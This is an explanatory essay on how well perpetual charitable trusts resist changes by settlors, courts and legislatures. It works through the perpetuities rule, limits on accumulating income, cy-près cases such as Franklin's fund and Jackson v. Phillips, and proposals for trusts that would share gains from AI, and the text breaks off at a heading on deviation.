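# How durable are perpetual charitable trusts? Courts, settlors, legislatures and the case of a trust for sharing AI gains

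## What a charitable trust is, and who might want to change one

A charitable trust is a legal arrangement in which one party owns property but must use it for a purpose that benefits the public, such as education or the relief of poverty. The form developed in England, and English and American law allow such a trust to continue indefinitely. Charitable trusts have funded schools, hospitals and museums for centuries. Campaigners now propose using one to hold part of the wealth that artificial intelligence may create and pay it out to the public. Whether a trust could do this depends on how well its terms withstand attempts to change them by people with money, influence or legal authority.

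### The parts of a trust

Suppose a woman transfers $1 million to a bank and signs a document telling the bank to use it to run a school in her town. She is the settlor, the person or company that creates a trust and puts property into it. The bank is the trustee. It legally owns the money and must use it for the school. The document is the trust deed (American lawyers usually say "trust instrument"). If she had told the bank to spend the money on her grandchildren, they would be the beneficiaries, the people for whose benefit a trustee holds property.

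A trust therefore separates legal ownership from benefit. An outline of the *1985 Trusts Convention* by the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body, identifies two features as most inherent to a trust: the property forms a separate fund, and the trustee is legally accountable for it. Article 2 of the convention, which Hong Kong's *Recognition of Trusts Ordinance* reproduces, adds that the fund is not part of the trustee's own estate, although title may be in the trustee's name. If the bank fails, its creditors cannot take the school's million. The *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute for American states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, has the same rule. Its official comment calls this the most significant difference between the Anglo-American trust and the devices of civil-law countries.

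A settlor may name herself as trustee. The founder could keep the million in an account under her own name and still owe all of it to the school, but an outsider would find it harder to notice if she stopped paying.

### Four legal forms

Small changes to the founder's instructions put her money into a different legal form. The table gives the usual American law for each form, and its rules on trusts come from the Uniform Trust Code.

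| Form | What the founder sets up | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private trust | A fund for her grandchildren's school fees | The grandchildren | She and all the grandchildren by agreement, or the grandchildren with a court's approval |
| Charitable trust | A fund to run a school for the town | The attorney general and, in many states, the founder | A court, or anyone to whom the deed gives a power to amend |
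| Non-charitable purpose trust | A fund to keep up her own grave | A person whom the deed names or a court appoints | A court, or anyone to whom the deed gives a power to amend |
| Charitable corporation | A non-profit company that owns and runs the school | The attorney general | Its board, though gifts made for a stated use stay tied to that use |

Private trusts are fairly easy to undo. Under the Code, the settlor and all the beneficiaries can agree to end an irrevocable trust, even if doing so conflicts with its central purpose. A charitable trust can't be ended this way because, in the legal sense, it has no beneficiaries. The pupils benefit from the school, but the trustee holds the fund for the community at large, and no group of pupils can give up the community's interest. The attorney general, the state's chief law officer, represents that interest in court.

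The settlor's own right to sue has expanded. Under the older rule, as stated by a Connecticut court and reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a donor had no standing (the right to bring a particular matter before a court) to enforce a completed charitable gift unless she had expressly reserved it. The Uniform Trust Code reversed this rule and lets the settlor, "among others", sue. The *Maine Revised Statutes* repeat the Code's sentence word for word.

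The legal definition of charity goes back to an English statute of 1601. The Code lists relief of poverty, advancement of education or religion, promotion of health, governmental purposes, and any other purpose whose achievement benefits the community. A fund for people who had lost their livelihoods to AI would probably qualify as relief of poverty. One that paid every adult the same sum, rich or poor, would have to qualify under the last and vaguest item. If only part of a trust is for charity, only that part is a charitable trust.

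A purpose trust serves a purpose that the law does not count as charitable. At common law nobody could force the trustee to carry it out, because there was no beneficiary and no public interest for the attorney general to defend. Modern statutes provide for an enforcer. The Code limits enforcement to 21 years, but puts the number in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) validates a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment". Delaware's Court of Chancery can modify both charitable and purpose trusts, but under the Delaware Code (2023) contrary terms in the deed override that power. Delaware law is relevant here because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate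 Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as part of a design to commit the company to safety and responsibility.

A charitable corporation is not a trust, although people often talk as if it were. It owns its property outright, and its directors can usually change its purposes by amending its charter, but they must still respect the restrictions on gifts made for a specific purpose. If the founder gave her million to a school corporation for scholarships, the attorney general could sue to keep it for scholarships even after the board had turned the school into a clinic. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the maker of ChatGPT, is a charitable corporation. Even lawyers find the boundaries awkward. Jill Horwitz, who leads the American Law Institute's restatement of charity law, told The ALI Adviser that the subject draws on trust law, state corporation statutes,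 tax regulations and common law dating from the 1600s.

### The commitment problem

People who expect to become rich often promise to give away much of their wealth, but the promise gets more expensive to keep as that wealth grows.

Suppose the school's founder holds shares worth $1 million and promises to give the school half of them in ten years. Breaking the promise today would gain her $500,000. If the shares rise a thousandfold, breaking it would gain her $500 million, but she would suffer about the same embarrassment and lose about as many friends. In general, if she has promised a fraction *s* of an asset worth *V*, and breaking the promise would be as bad for her as losing a sum of money *c*, then a purely self-interested founder will keep it while *c* is greater than *sV*. Generosity helps, but nothing ensures that it grows with the value of the shares. A promise about a future fortune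 is therefore worth something to the public only if *c* is very large or if she cannot break the promise.

Anthropic's seven co-founders are a current example. In January 2026 they were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate of about $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported that their stock was worth about $99 billion by October. After the company's flotation in November, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the pledged 80% at $112 billion. Part of this fivefold rise reflects a low starting figure, because the January estimate left out fundraising talks at nearly double the previous valuation. Anthropic's share prospectus, quoted in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes,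 2026), describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" with no legal force, and leaves timing, amounts and recipients open. Nothing here suggests that the founders mean to back out, but the public has only their word that they will give the money.

The best time to get a founder to commit to sharing her wealth is before she has it. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a "Windfall Clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to share extreme profits. Valenti gives the reasoning in a personal newsletter, *The Intelligence Dividend*: "Commitments are cheap before windfalls and impossible after." "Impossible" is too strong, since people do give away fortunes they already hold. But a founder who signs away half of a million she may never receive gives up far less, in her own eyes, than one who signs away half a billion.

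An irrevocable trust seems to solve this problem, because the settlor keeps no power to take the property back. Once the founder has moved her shares to the bank on those terms, she no longer has to decide each year whether to honor her promise or keep the money. The bank legally owns the shares and owes its duty to the school, and any rise in their value belongs to the fund. The deed has to say that the trust is irrevocable. Most American states used to presume that a trust was irrevocable unless the settlor had shown otherwise. The Uniform Trust Code reversed that presumption for new trusts, on the ground that a deed silent on the point was probably written by an amateur who wanted a substitute for a will. In a state that follows the Code's rule, a founder who leaves out the word "irrevocable" can take the school's money back.

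Making a trust irrevocable takes away only the settlor's power to revoke it. A trustee can still ask a court for new terms, and a state can still pass a law that changes them.

### What an AI benefit trust would hold

An AI benefit trust is an existing or proposed trust that holds shares or profit claims in AI companies for the public's benefit. A profit claim is a contractual right to part of a company's future earnings. It can be trust property because, under the Code's comments, a trust's only asset can be an enforceable promise, which a later trustee can enforce if the first one resigns or dies. A company could therefore bind itself to share profits before it has any.

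The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* presents one such proposal, a global safety net against joblessness caused by AI. Other arrangements are borderline cases. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million of the company's shares, 5% of the total, worth about $74 billion in late November, according to Canelakes. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still owns the shares indirectly. The company has said it will publish the fund's governance terms in the coming months. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how tightly those terms restrict what it can do with the shares.

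### Three challengers

Charitable trusts have repeatedly faced challenges from settlors who changed their minds, courts asked to modernise the terms, and legislatures that wanted the money.

The school's founder may want to change the trust because she has quarrelled with the headmaster, lost her other savings or come to prefer hospitals. An individual settlor will eventually die, but a company that creates a trust may still exist a century later, with directors who never agreed to the gift and shareholders who want it back. A settlor who cannot revoke the trust can still pressure the trustees and, in states that follow the Code, can petition a court to remove them or to modify the trust.

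Courts usually get involved because trustees ask them to, for example when the town has shrunk or the deed fixes a teacher's salary in 1890 dollars. A judge can then use cy-près, the power to give a failed charitable trust a new purpose close to the old one, or deviation, the power to change how a trust is run while keeping its purpose. Sources disagree about how willing judges should be to do this. Dale (2017) quotes a draft of the American Law Institute's principles under which the policy of holding to a donor's terms "increasingly weakens" as time passes. Yet *An Introduction to the Law and Regulation of Non-Profit Organizations* describes American courts and regulators as enforcing gifts on their terms even where they think other terms would serve the public better. Both accounts can be right if judges become more willing to change a trust as it ages, but then a founder planning for centuries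 could rely less on her terms. Judges get involved sooner when the drafting is vague. If the founder leaves her million simply "to charity" and gives nobody the job of choosing, the Code lets the court pick the purpose.

A legislature may want a trust's assets even if it has no objection to the trust itself. In June 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to tax large AI companies in stock for a public fund. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* sets the tax at 50% of all outstanding equity in AI companies with at least $200 million in related yearly receipts, due 90 days after enactment. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* estimates that stake at $7 trillion and defends payment in shares by citing a 1929 ruling in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Fortune (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law,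 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he favoured public equity but not a 50% stake. But Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported a survey in which 69% backed a transfer of that size.

Unless such a law exempted charities, a trust with 5% of an AI company would end up with about 2.5%, and the lawmakers could truthfully say that they too were sharing the gains of AI with the public. Their own fund would be no safer, because a later Congress could pass a statute to spend the money that an earlier one had put into a Treasury account.

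### What resistance means, and how anyone could know

A trust may block a change outright, as when a judge refuses the founder's petition and the school carries on. Even a trust that can't block a change may delay it, as when a school keeps teaching through eight years of litigation. It may also deter challengers if they would have to pay compensation, leave part of the fund behind or take the blame in public. Delay could matter a good deal for an AI benefit trust. If AI displaces many workers within a few years, a trust that pays them through those years will have achieved much of its purpose even if it loses in the end. Resistance is not always desirable, though, because the same obstacles would hold up a sensible repair to a badly drafted deed.

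The evidence on how trusts fare is patchy. Statutes and deeds show who holds a power but not how often anyone uses it, and legislatures change model statutes when enacting them. Kansas's drafting committee, for example, removed the word "not" from a sentence on private trusts in the Uniform Trust Code, which reversed its meaning. Reported judgments show the powers in use, but they come from disputes. A trust that has run the same school without dispute for 150 years produces no judgments, so counting cases makes trusts look more contested than they are. Where a trust controls a listed company, share prices can be used to estimate what its control costs investors, though only for that company at that moment. Historians have recorded large confiscations, such as Henry VIII's seizure of the English monasteries, far more fully than small ones or the endowments that rulers left alone. The governing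 documents of the AI companies are the most directly relevant to an AI benefit trust, but they are only a few years old.

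## How long a trust may last: the perpetuities rule and trusts built to run for centuries

A founder who leaves money in trust for a town school can tell her trustees to keep the trust going forever. If she leaves the money to her descendants instead, the law has traditionally limited how long the trust can last. A fund meant to share AI gains indefinitely would have to either count as charitable, which would exempt it from the limit, or use the law of a place that has dropped the limit. Either way, separate rules restrict how long trustees can save income before spending it.

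### The rule and its deadline

The rule against perpetuities voids an interest in property that might vest too far in the future. An interest vests when it is clear who holds it and they have no further conditions to meet. The deadline is 21 years after the death of the last relevant person who was alive when the gift took effect (lawyers call such people "lives in being"). Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain the length of the period as a compromise that lets an owner provide for anyone he could have known, and for the next generation until it comes of age.

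At common law, a gift is void from the start if the interest could conceivably vest too late, even if it will probably vest in time.

Suppose a father dies in 2026, leaving a fund in trust. The trustees must pay the income to his son for life, then to the son's widow for life, and then divide the fund among the son's descendants who are alive when she dies. The son is 45 and married, but he might divorce and, in 2055, marry a woman born in 2030. Because she was not alive in 2026, her life cannot extend the deadline. If the son and all the other relevant people alive in 2026 had died by 2080, the deadline would fall 21 years later, in 2101. The widow might live until 2120, and until then nobody would know which descendants were to share the fund. The gift to the descendants is therefore void on the day the father dies, even if the son never divorces. The gifts of income to the son and his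 widow are valid.

Results like this gave the rule a bad reputation, and from the 1950s American states softened it. Some told judges to wait and see what actually happened. A uniform statute of 1986, which about half the states had adopted in some form by 2005, allows 90 years for this wait. Lawyers also learned to add a clause that saves a trust from an overlooked breach of the rule. With careful drafting, a private trust could last about a century even under the old rule.

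The perpetuities rule limits how long interests can take to vest, not how long a trust lasts. But once the perpetuities period ends, all the beneficiaries are known and can agree to end the trust, and the settlor cannot prevent them.

### Why charities are exempt, and where the exemption stops

A charitable trust has no descendants waiting to qualify. When the founder transfers her million to the school's trustee, the whole gift belongs to charity from that day. Pupils may benefit for centuries, but none owns a share that has to vest. The rule is also less needed for charitable trusts. It exists partly to limit "dead hand" control, meaning the power of dead owners over living people's property, and a court can loosen this control in a charitable trust by changing terms that no longer work.

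The exemption does not cover every gift that mentions a charity. If a man leaves a farm to his family until his line dies out, and then to a hospital, the hospital's interest is void because the property might not reach charity for 300 years. The same problem affects many gifts over, which are clauses that pass the property to someone else if a stated condition is broken. The founder of a charitable school can generally provide that its money will go to a hospital if the school closes, no matter how far in the future, because the money would stay in charity. If she names her descendants instead of the hospital, the ordinary time limit applies.

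Most importantly, the purpose must be charitable in the legal sense, which means it must fit a recognised heading such as education, benefit the public and reach an indefinite number of people. A kind gift to a large group can still fail this test.

### Holiday money for 458 children

Charles Henry of Winchester, Virginia, signed his will on April 21, 1949, and died two days later. He left $86,000 and no close relatives. He wanted a bank to hold the estate in trust and divide the income equally among the children in the first three grades of the John Kerr School. The bank was to pay them in cash on the last school day before Easter and again before Christmas, and each child was to use the money for education. About 458 children would have shared the income, so at a 4% return each payment would have been about $3.75.

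One of Henry's next of kin sued, arguing that the trust was private and broke the perpetuities rule. The Supreme Court of Virginia agreed in *Shenandoah Valley National Bank v. Taylor* (1951). It accepted that courts should read a gift generously if that would save it as charity, but it found no educational purpose here because the bank's duty ended when it handed over the cash. The bank had no control over how a child spent the money, and the court thought that telling small children to spend it on education would be "wholly impotent".

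The trust did not relieve poverty either, since a rich child would get the same as a poor one. The bank's remaining argument was that making children happy benefited the community. The judges answered with an illustration from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow. In it, a trust pays a sum each year to every inhabitant of a city, "whether rich or poor". Such a trust is not charitable, because each person gains something but the community as such does not.

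Henry's trust was therefore private. It would have kept paying children born long after any permitted period, so it was void. The bank also invoked Virginia's cy-près statute, but the judges held that a court could use it only to repair a charitable gift, not to turn a private gift into a charitable one.

### What the case means for an AI dividend

A fund that pays every person the same AI dividend is the *Restatement*'s illustration on a larger scale. Courts in other states need not follow a 1951 Virginia judgment, and a lawyer could argue that an income to replace lost wages does more for a community than $3.75 at Christmas. But the Virginia judges reviewed the cases the bank cited and found that courts had upheld gifts that merely made people richer only after concluding that the recipients were poor. They also quoted a treatise under which a gift must improve people's condition in a way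 that is "not merely financial".

One answer is to pay only people in need. The Supreme Court of Virginia approved of a Nebraska case in which a man had left $6,000 to a Norwegian parish. The interest went each Christmas to needy servant girls and to the widows and orphans of sailors and fishermen. An AI fund could likewise pay people below a set income or people who had lost their jobs. It would then have to measure need, and it would no longer pay everyone.

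The deed could also give the trustees discretion. In the Nebraska case, the trustees were the local pastor and two officials, and the judges inferred from the trustees' knowledge of the parish that they had the power to choose deserving recipients. Henry had required equal shares, so the bank had no such discretion. A Connecticut court went further. If a class generally contained needy people, the court presumed that the donor had meant to benefit only those members. If AI left most of a region's workers without jobs, a fund for the region's residents could rely on that presumption, but residents who were still rich would get nothing.

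Paying for services would avoid the means test. In 1918 an English court upheld a fund for an annual outing for the schoolchildren of Turton, because the trustees ran the outing and it could support the children's lessons. Five years later another English court struck down a gift to buy a pennyworth of sweets for each child under 14 in a parish. On this reasoning an AI trust could fund schooling or medical care for both rich and poor. It could also give the money to a government to distribute, since governmental purposes count as charitable, though lawmakers could then spend it on something else.

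None of these designs guarantees everyone equal cash. A settlor who insists on that can forgo the charitable exemption and look for a state that has abolished the perpetuities rule.

### How states competed to abolish the rule

By Sitkoff and Schanzenbach's count, twenty states had validated perpetual private trusts by the end of 2004. Virginia was among the states that had abolished the perpetuities rule by late 2005. Some legislatures had kept a limit in name: 360 years in Florida, 365 in Nevada, and 1,000 in Utah and Wyoming.

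Taxes were the main cause. In 1986 Congress taxed transfers that skip a generation, such as a gift from a grandmother to her grandson. It exempted the first $1 million from each donor and later raised the figure. Congress set no time limit on the exemption, so an exempt trust could last as long as state perpetuities law allowed. In a state without the rule, a family could keep the fund free of these taxes forever. In a book on Delaware trusts, Richard Nenno calculated that $1 million growing at 5% a year would reach $131.5 million after a century, but only $10.4 million if it were taxed every 25 years. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubted his assumptions, but the example shows why clients were interested.

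Delaware abolished the rule for trusts of personal property in 1995. According to the bill's official synopsis, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had gained a "competitive advantage" by acting earlier. In New Jersey the bankers' association sponsored the repeal. Repeal brings fees to local banks because a settlor normally appoints a trustee in the state whose law she wants.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimated how much trust money states gained by abolishing the rule, using the annual reports that banks and trust companies filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. They compared the change in trust assets in those states with the change in states that kept the rule, adjusting for population, income and other trust laws. Abolition raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and its average account by about $200,000. Across 17 states, the increase came to roughly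 $100 billion, a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $11 billion to $200 billion. The data don't distinguish new trusts from old ones that moved, and they omit trustees who do not report to federal regulators. Bank mergers could also have distorted the figures, since a merger can shift reported assets to another state without any settlor choosing that state's law. The researchers dropped the years affected by one large merger and got similar results from average account sizes, which mergers should affect less.

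They also found that states that abolished the rule gained measurable trust business only if they did not tax the income of trusts from elsewhere. In *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006) found that abolition had brought states no extra trust business before the 1986 tax. Most of these settlors apparently wanted to save tax and had little interest in perpetuity for its own sake.

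A dividend fund could use the same statutes, but as a private trust it would have no attorney general to enforce it and would normally not get a charity's tax exemption. It would also depend for centuries on laws that legislatures passed within a few years because banks asked for them.

### Limits on saving income

Trustees accumulate income when they add it to a trust's capital instead of spending it. Founders like long accumulation because compound growth can turn a modest gift into a large one. Judges have been warier, since the public may get nothing for generations. The charitable exemption from the perpetuities rule does not settle whether trustees may accumulate income for so long.

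American courts ask whether an accumulation is reasonable, given the charity's purposes and circumstances. In England, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 generally lets the trustees of a new charity accumulate income for only 21 years, or until the settlor's death if the deed says so. After that, they must apply the income to the charity's purposes unless a court or the Charity Commission, which regulates English charities, authorises a longer period. The same Act removed the separate limit on accumulation for private trusts and gave them a perpetuity period of 125 years. An English family trust can therefore save its income for about a century longer than most charities, although a charity may exist forever.

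### Franklin's 200 years

Benjamin Franklin died in 1790 and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen starting businesses. The interest would enlarge each fund, and the city would spend most of it after 100 years and the rest after 200.

Franklin's forecast assumed that all the money would always be out on loan, so the fund would grow by 5% a year. After a century, £1,000 would become £1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about £131,500, which Franklin gave as £131,000. He told the managers to spend £100,000 of it on public works such as bridges and baths, and to lend out the other £31,000 for a second century. He expected this to grow to £4,061,000, which is exactly 31,000 × 131. He left £3 million of that to the state and the rest to the city, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

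The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts recounts the Boston fund's history in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). The managers made their first loan in 1791 and their last to a married apprentice in about 1886, when few young men were still formally apprenticed. In 1893 they released $322,490 for public use, about two-thirds of the £100,000 Franklin had expected, which was worth about $487,000 at the exchange rate of the time. The payment was also late, which Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records* attributes to a failed lawsuit by Franklin's heirs. A dispute over who the rightful managers were then caused further delay, and the technical school funded by the money did not open until 1908.

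The second century ended on June 30, 1991, when the fund held about $4.65 million. At roughly $1.60 to the pound, Franklin's forecast would have been $6.5 million, so Boston seems to have reached about 70% of it. This overstates the fund's performance, because the pound had lost about two-thirds of its dollar value since the 1890s. A comparison in dollars is fairer. If the managers followed Franklin's proportions in 1893, they kept back about $100,000, which would have grown to almost $12 million by 1991 at 5% a year. It actually grew at about 4% a year, which left the fund with less than half that amount.

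Philadelphia's fund ended up smaller. Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?* puts it at about $2 million in 1990, while Woltman's *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (1990) gives about $520,000. The figures are compatible if $520,000 was the city's share alone, because Franklin left the city 26% of the final sum. Part of the state's money went to community foundations across Pennsylvania. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* records an $850,000 gift to the museum.

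State lawmakers twice tried to decide in advance who would get Boston's fund. In 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to give the money to the technical school at once, subject to the court's approval. The school was short of funds, and a state commission had argued that the country needed more technicians to compete with the Soviet Union. The court refused in 1960. It reasoned that although the loans had stopped, the fund could still make the gifts Franklin wanted at the end of each century. A 1977 bill would have given the money to Boston University when the fund's term ended in 1991, but it failed after the judges advised that it would be unconstitutional.

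### Holdeen's 500 to 1,000 years

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, thought that governments should fund themselves from investment income instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, each meant to last between 500 and 1,000 years. He put modest sums into them and relied on compound growth.

At 4% a year, money doubles about every 17.7 years. Over 500 years it doubles just over 28 times, growing by a factor of about 330 million. A trust that started with $1 million and spent nothing would end with about $330 trillion, several times what the world now produces in a year.

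Holdeen's deeds were less extreme. His 1945 trust told the trustees to pay out one five-hundredth of the income for each year that had passed since July 1944. The payout would start at almost nothing, reach half the income after 250 years and all of it after 500. Under this rule, $1 million earning 4% would grow to only about $19 billion. A 1,000-year trust with the same design would still reach around $370 trillion.

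The trusts had grown to more than $12 million, by one estimate, when the trustees asked a Pennsylvania court whether the plan was valid. The trial judge struck down the accumulation, relying on a 1964 case in which the state's highest court had rejected 400 years of accumulation as "charitably purposeless". Nobody defended the full terms on appeal to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979). Even the trustees, Holdeen's son and daughter, asked the court only to "prune his scheme, not to uproot it", and the judges held that the trustees had no standing to appeal.

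The real dispute was over the income the trustees had already saved. Pennsylvania wanted it, and argued that the accumulation should count as invalid only from the date of the ruling. The judges held that accumulating income for 500 years had been unreasonable from the start. They gave the savings to the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body, because Holdeen had named it to receive any income the trustees could not lawfully accumulate. The trusts survived, and the association became entitled to all their future income.

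### Britain's National Fund

In 1927 the banker Gaspard Farrer offered the British government £500,000 towards paying off the national debt. He wanted private trustees to invest it and publish accounts every year, because he believed seeing the fund grow would persuade other rich men to contribute. The trustees were to accumulate the income until the fund, alone or with others like it, could pay off the whole debt. Parliament first had to pass a special Act to permit such a long accumulation. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, welcomed the gift as a contribution to the "ultimate – though yet distant" end of the debt.

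The fund made little progress towards paying off the national debt. According to the England and Wales High Court's *HM Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd* (2022), Farrer's gift had equalled about 0.007% of the debt. By 2021 the fund held about £600 million and the debt was £2,278 billion, so the share had risen to 0.026%. At that pace, the fund would have needed nearly six more centuries to cover the debt. That estimate depends on further gifts, and nobody had contributed since 1985.

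The attorney general asked the court to release the money. In 2020 Mr Justice Zacaroli held that Farrer had made a valid charitable trust and that the gift to charity had been immediate and unconditional, so the trust could begin before the debt became payable in full. But the trust's main purpose was now impossible, so the court could use cy-près to approve a new one. Keeping the old purpose would have left the fund "in limbo indefinitely", according to WTLR's *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v HM Attorney General* (2024).

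The trustee proposed a grant-making charity for the whole country. The attorney general wanted to put the money towards the debt straight away, and in 2022 the judge chose her plan as closer to what Farrer had intended. An economist had told the judge that this would save the government about £5.6 million a year in interest, enough for an extra £1.19 per primary-school pupil. The Court of Appeal agreed that the effect was negligible but upheld the decision.

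### Existing forever and saving forever

The judges in these cases never objected to a trust merely because it was old or meant to last for centuries. But a trust's right to exist forever does not let it accumulate income indefinitely, and judges intervened against Holdeen and the National Fund because the trustees were storing up income for a day that was absurdly far off or would never come. Franklin's fund ran for 200 years without such intervention, and its terms were more moderate. Its managers lent money to tradesmen for much of the first century, the city received a large payment halfway through, and the plan had an end date.

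The trustees of an AI benefit trust might want to save its early dividends until AI had put many people out of work. Saving for ten or twenty years to meet a need they can describe would be much easier to defend than Holdeen's plan, and in England it could fit within the 21-year limit. If the trust held shares in a company that reinvested all its profits, the trustees would have no income to accumulate, however much the shares rose. The limits on accumulation would not obviously apply, although the public would wait just as long for its money. A settlor who wants the trustees to save for longer can do as Holdeen did and name another charity to receive the income if a court forbids the accumulation.

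## The law that lets courts rewrite a charitable trust

Courts can rewrite the terms of a charitable trust even if it complies with the limits on duration and saving. They can replace a failed purpose under the doctrine of cy-près and change how the trust is run under the doctrine of deviation. Both powers have become easier to use since the nineteenth century.

### Two powers with one name

"Cy-près" comes from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", but the idea is older than the phrase. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, recounts how a Roman city received a legacy for yearly games in the donor's memory, though such games were then illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to return the money to the heirs, and advised them and the city's leading men to find a lawful way to preserve the donor's memory.

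In England two powers shared the name. The king could redirect a gift whose purpose was illegal, or one made to "charity" with no trustee or stated use, and he did not have to respect the donor's wishes. In a 1754 case, a donor had left £1,200 for an assembly to study Jewish law, which English law did not then accept as a charitable purpose. The king gave £1,000 of it to the Foundling Hospital, a home for abandoned children, to support a preacher and teach the children Christianity. The Court of Chancery, which supervised trusts, had a narrower power. It could depart from a donor's instructions only to carry out his broader aim.

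After independence many American judges saw cy-près as a royal privilege and rejected it. By 1860 courts in fifteen states had considered the doctrine, and about ten had rejected it. Rejecting it did not make a founder's terms safer, because if the trustees could no longer carry out the terms, the trust failed and the founder's heirs could claim the money.

### Francis Jackson's will

The classic American case is *Jackson v. Phillips*, decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in 1867. The opinion, which Justia lists as *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others*, distinguishes the judges' power from the king's and works through each question a court must answer before giving a trust a new purpose.

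Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left $10,000 to a board of trustees, including the abolitionists William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to "create a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery". He left the same board $2,000 to help fugitive slaves, and gave another board $5,000 to campaign for laws granting women equal rights. Much of the rest of his estate was eventually to go to the same causes. His executor asked the court whether the gifts were valid, and some of his relatives argued that they were not. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

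Only a charitable gift qualified for cy-près, as in the later case of Charles Henry's holiday money. The judges held that the two gifts concerning slavery were charitable, but that the women's rights gift was not, because it aimed to change the law. The third of the remaining estate that Jackson had set aside for it would therefore go to his heirs.

The court then had to decide whether the charitable purpose had failed. The judges would not change a workable trust "upon considerations of policy or convenience", but these trustees could no longer campaign against slavery or help people escape from it. The relatives argued that the trust had achieved its purpose, since Jackson had wanted to free the slaves, not to feed or educate them.

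The answer depended on whether Jackson had a general charitable intent, meaning a wish broader than the exact task he had set. The judges found that he did. He had hoped that his board would become a permanent organisation and attract gifts from "the friends of the slave", and he had not told it to close once slavery ended. They concluded that he had wanted to educate the public morally and to improve the lives of Black Americans, and neither aim had been fully achieved.

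The court then had to choose a new purpose close to the old one, and it asked one of its officers, called a master, to propose it. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to spend part of the larger fund on the *Anti-Slavery Standard*, a weekly paper that was now demanding political rights for the freed slaves. The other three wanted to give all of it to a society that ran schools for freed slaves in the South. The master chose the schools, because a paper with at most 3,000 copies in circulation would do little for the freed slaves, and the court agreed. The $1,049.90 left in the fugitives' fund went to poor Black people in and around Boston, with preference for those who had escaped from slavery.

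Counsel Stack's *Attorney General v. Garrison* records that a majority of the trustees (Phillips, Jackson's brother Edmund and two others) still wanted to give the schools no more than $5,000. The court held them to its decree. Once the trust's purpose had failed, a court officer's view of what Jackson would have wanted outweighed his brother's. Jackson had picked the trustees himself and told them to spend the money "without any responsibility to any one", but the judges had already declared that instruction void.

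The judges justified this power by reasoning that courts need more discretion over a charity than over a private trust, because the law lets a charity last forever and the chance that its founder's scheme will fail rises with time. They also held that a founder could not have the permanence of a charity while removing the safeguards that protect the public.

### Reading a dead founder's mind

Small differences in wording can lead courts to redirect similar trusts to different purposes. The Massachusetts judges discussed two English funds for freeing slaves. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 "to redeem poor slaves", and by 1827 the fund had grown a hundredfold. After Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, the English court used the money to educate the people freed there. In 1723 Thomas Betton left half the income of his estate to free British slaves in Turkey or Barbary. When hardly any could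 be found, the court gave that half to charity schools in England and Wales. The judge explained that he kept Betton's money out of the colonies because Betton had named the places where the slaves were to be freed.

General intent is even harder to establish, since few founders write about what should happen if their plans fail. According to *Beyond Donor Intent*, under the traditional rule, if the trustee can't prove general intent, the money goes back to the settlor or, more often, the settlor's estate. A Connecticut court applied that rule severely in 1963. A man had set up a trust for Jewish citizens in his native Poland, and the fund had stopped operating after the Holocaust. Ryan records that the court found no general intent and refused to use cy-près.

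Judges can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Around 1950 the painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave 101 works of art to Fisk University in Nashville on condition that the university display them together and never sell them. By 2005 Fisk was short of money, and it later asked to sell a half share of the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million. The trial judge decided that O'Keeffe had wanted only what she specified, but the appeal court decided that she had wanted to promote the study of art in Nashville and the South. The sale eventually went through, and the dispute ended in 2012.

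A court may redirect a charitable gift even when the donor made it for an "exclusive" use. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Missouri considered a gift to Washington University "for the exclusive use and benefit" of its dental alumni fund. According to Ott Law's *Louise Obermeyer, Individually and as Assignee of Stockeley P. Towles*, the court found a general charitable intent, and the money went to two professorships related to dentistry rather than to the donor's great-great-nieces, who had sued.

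### Why lawyers prefer deviation

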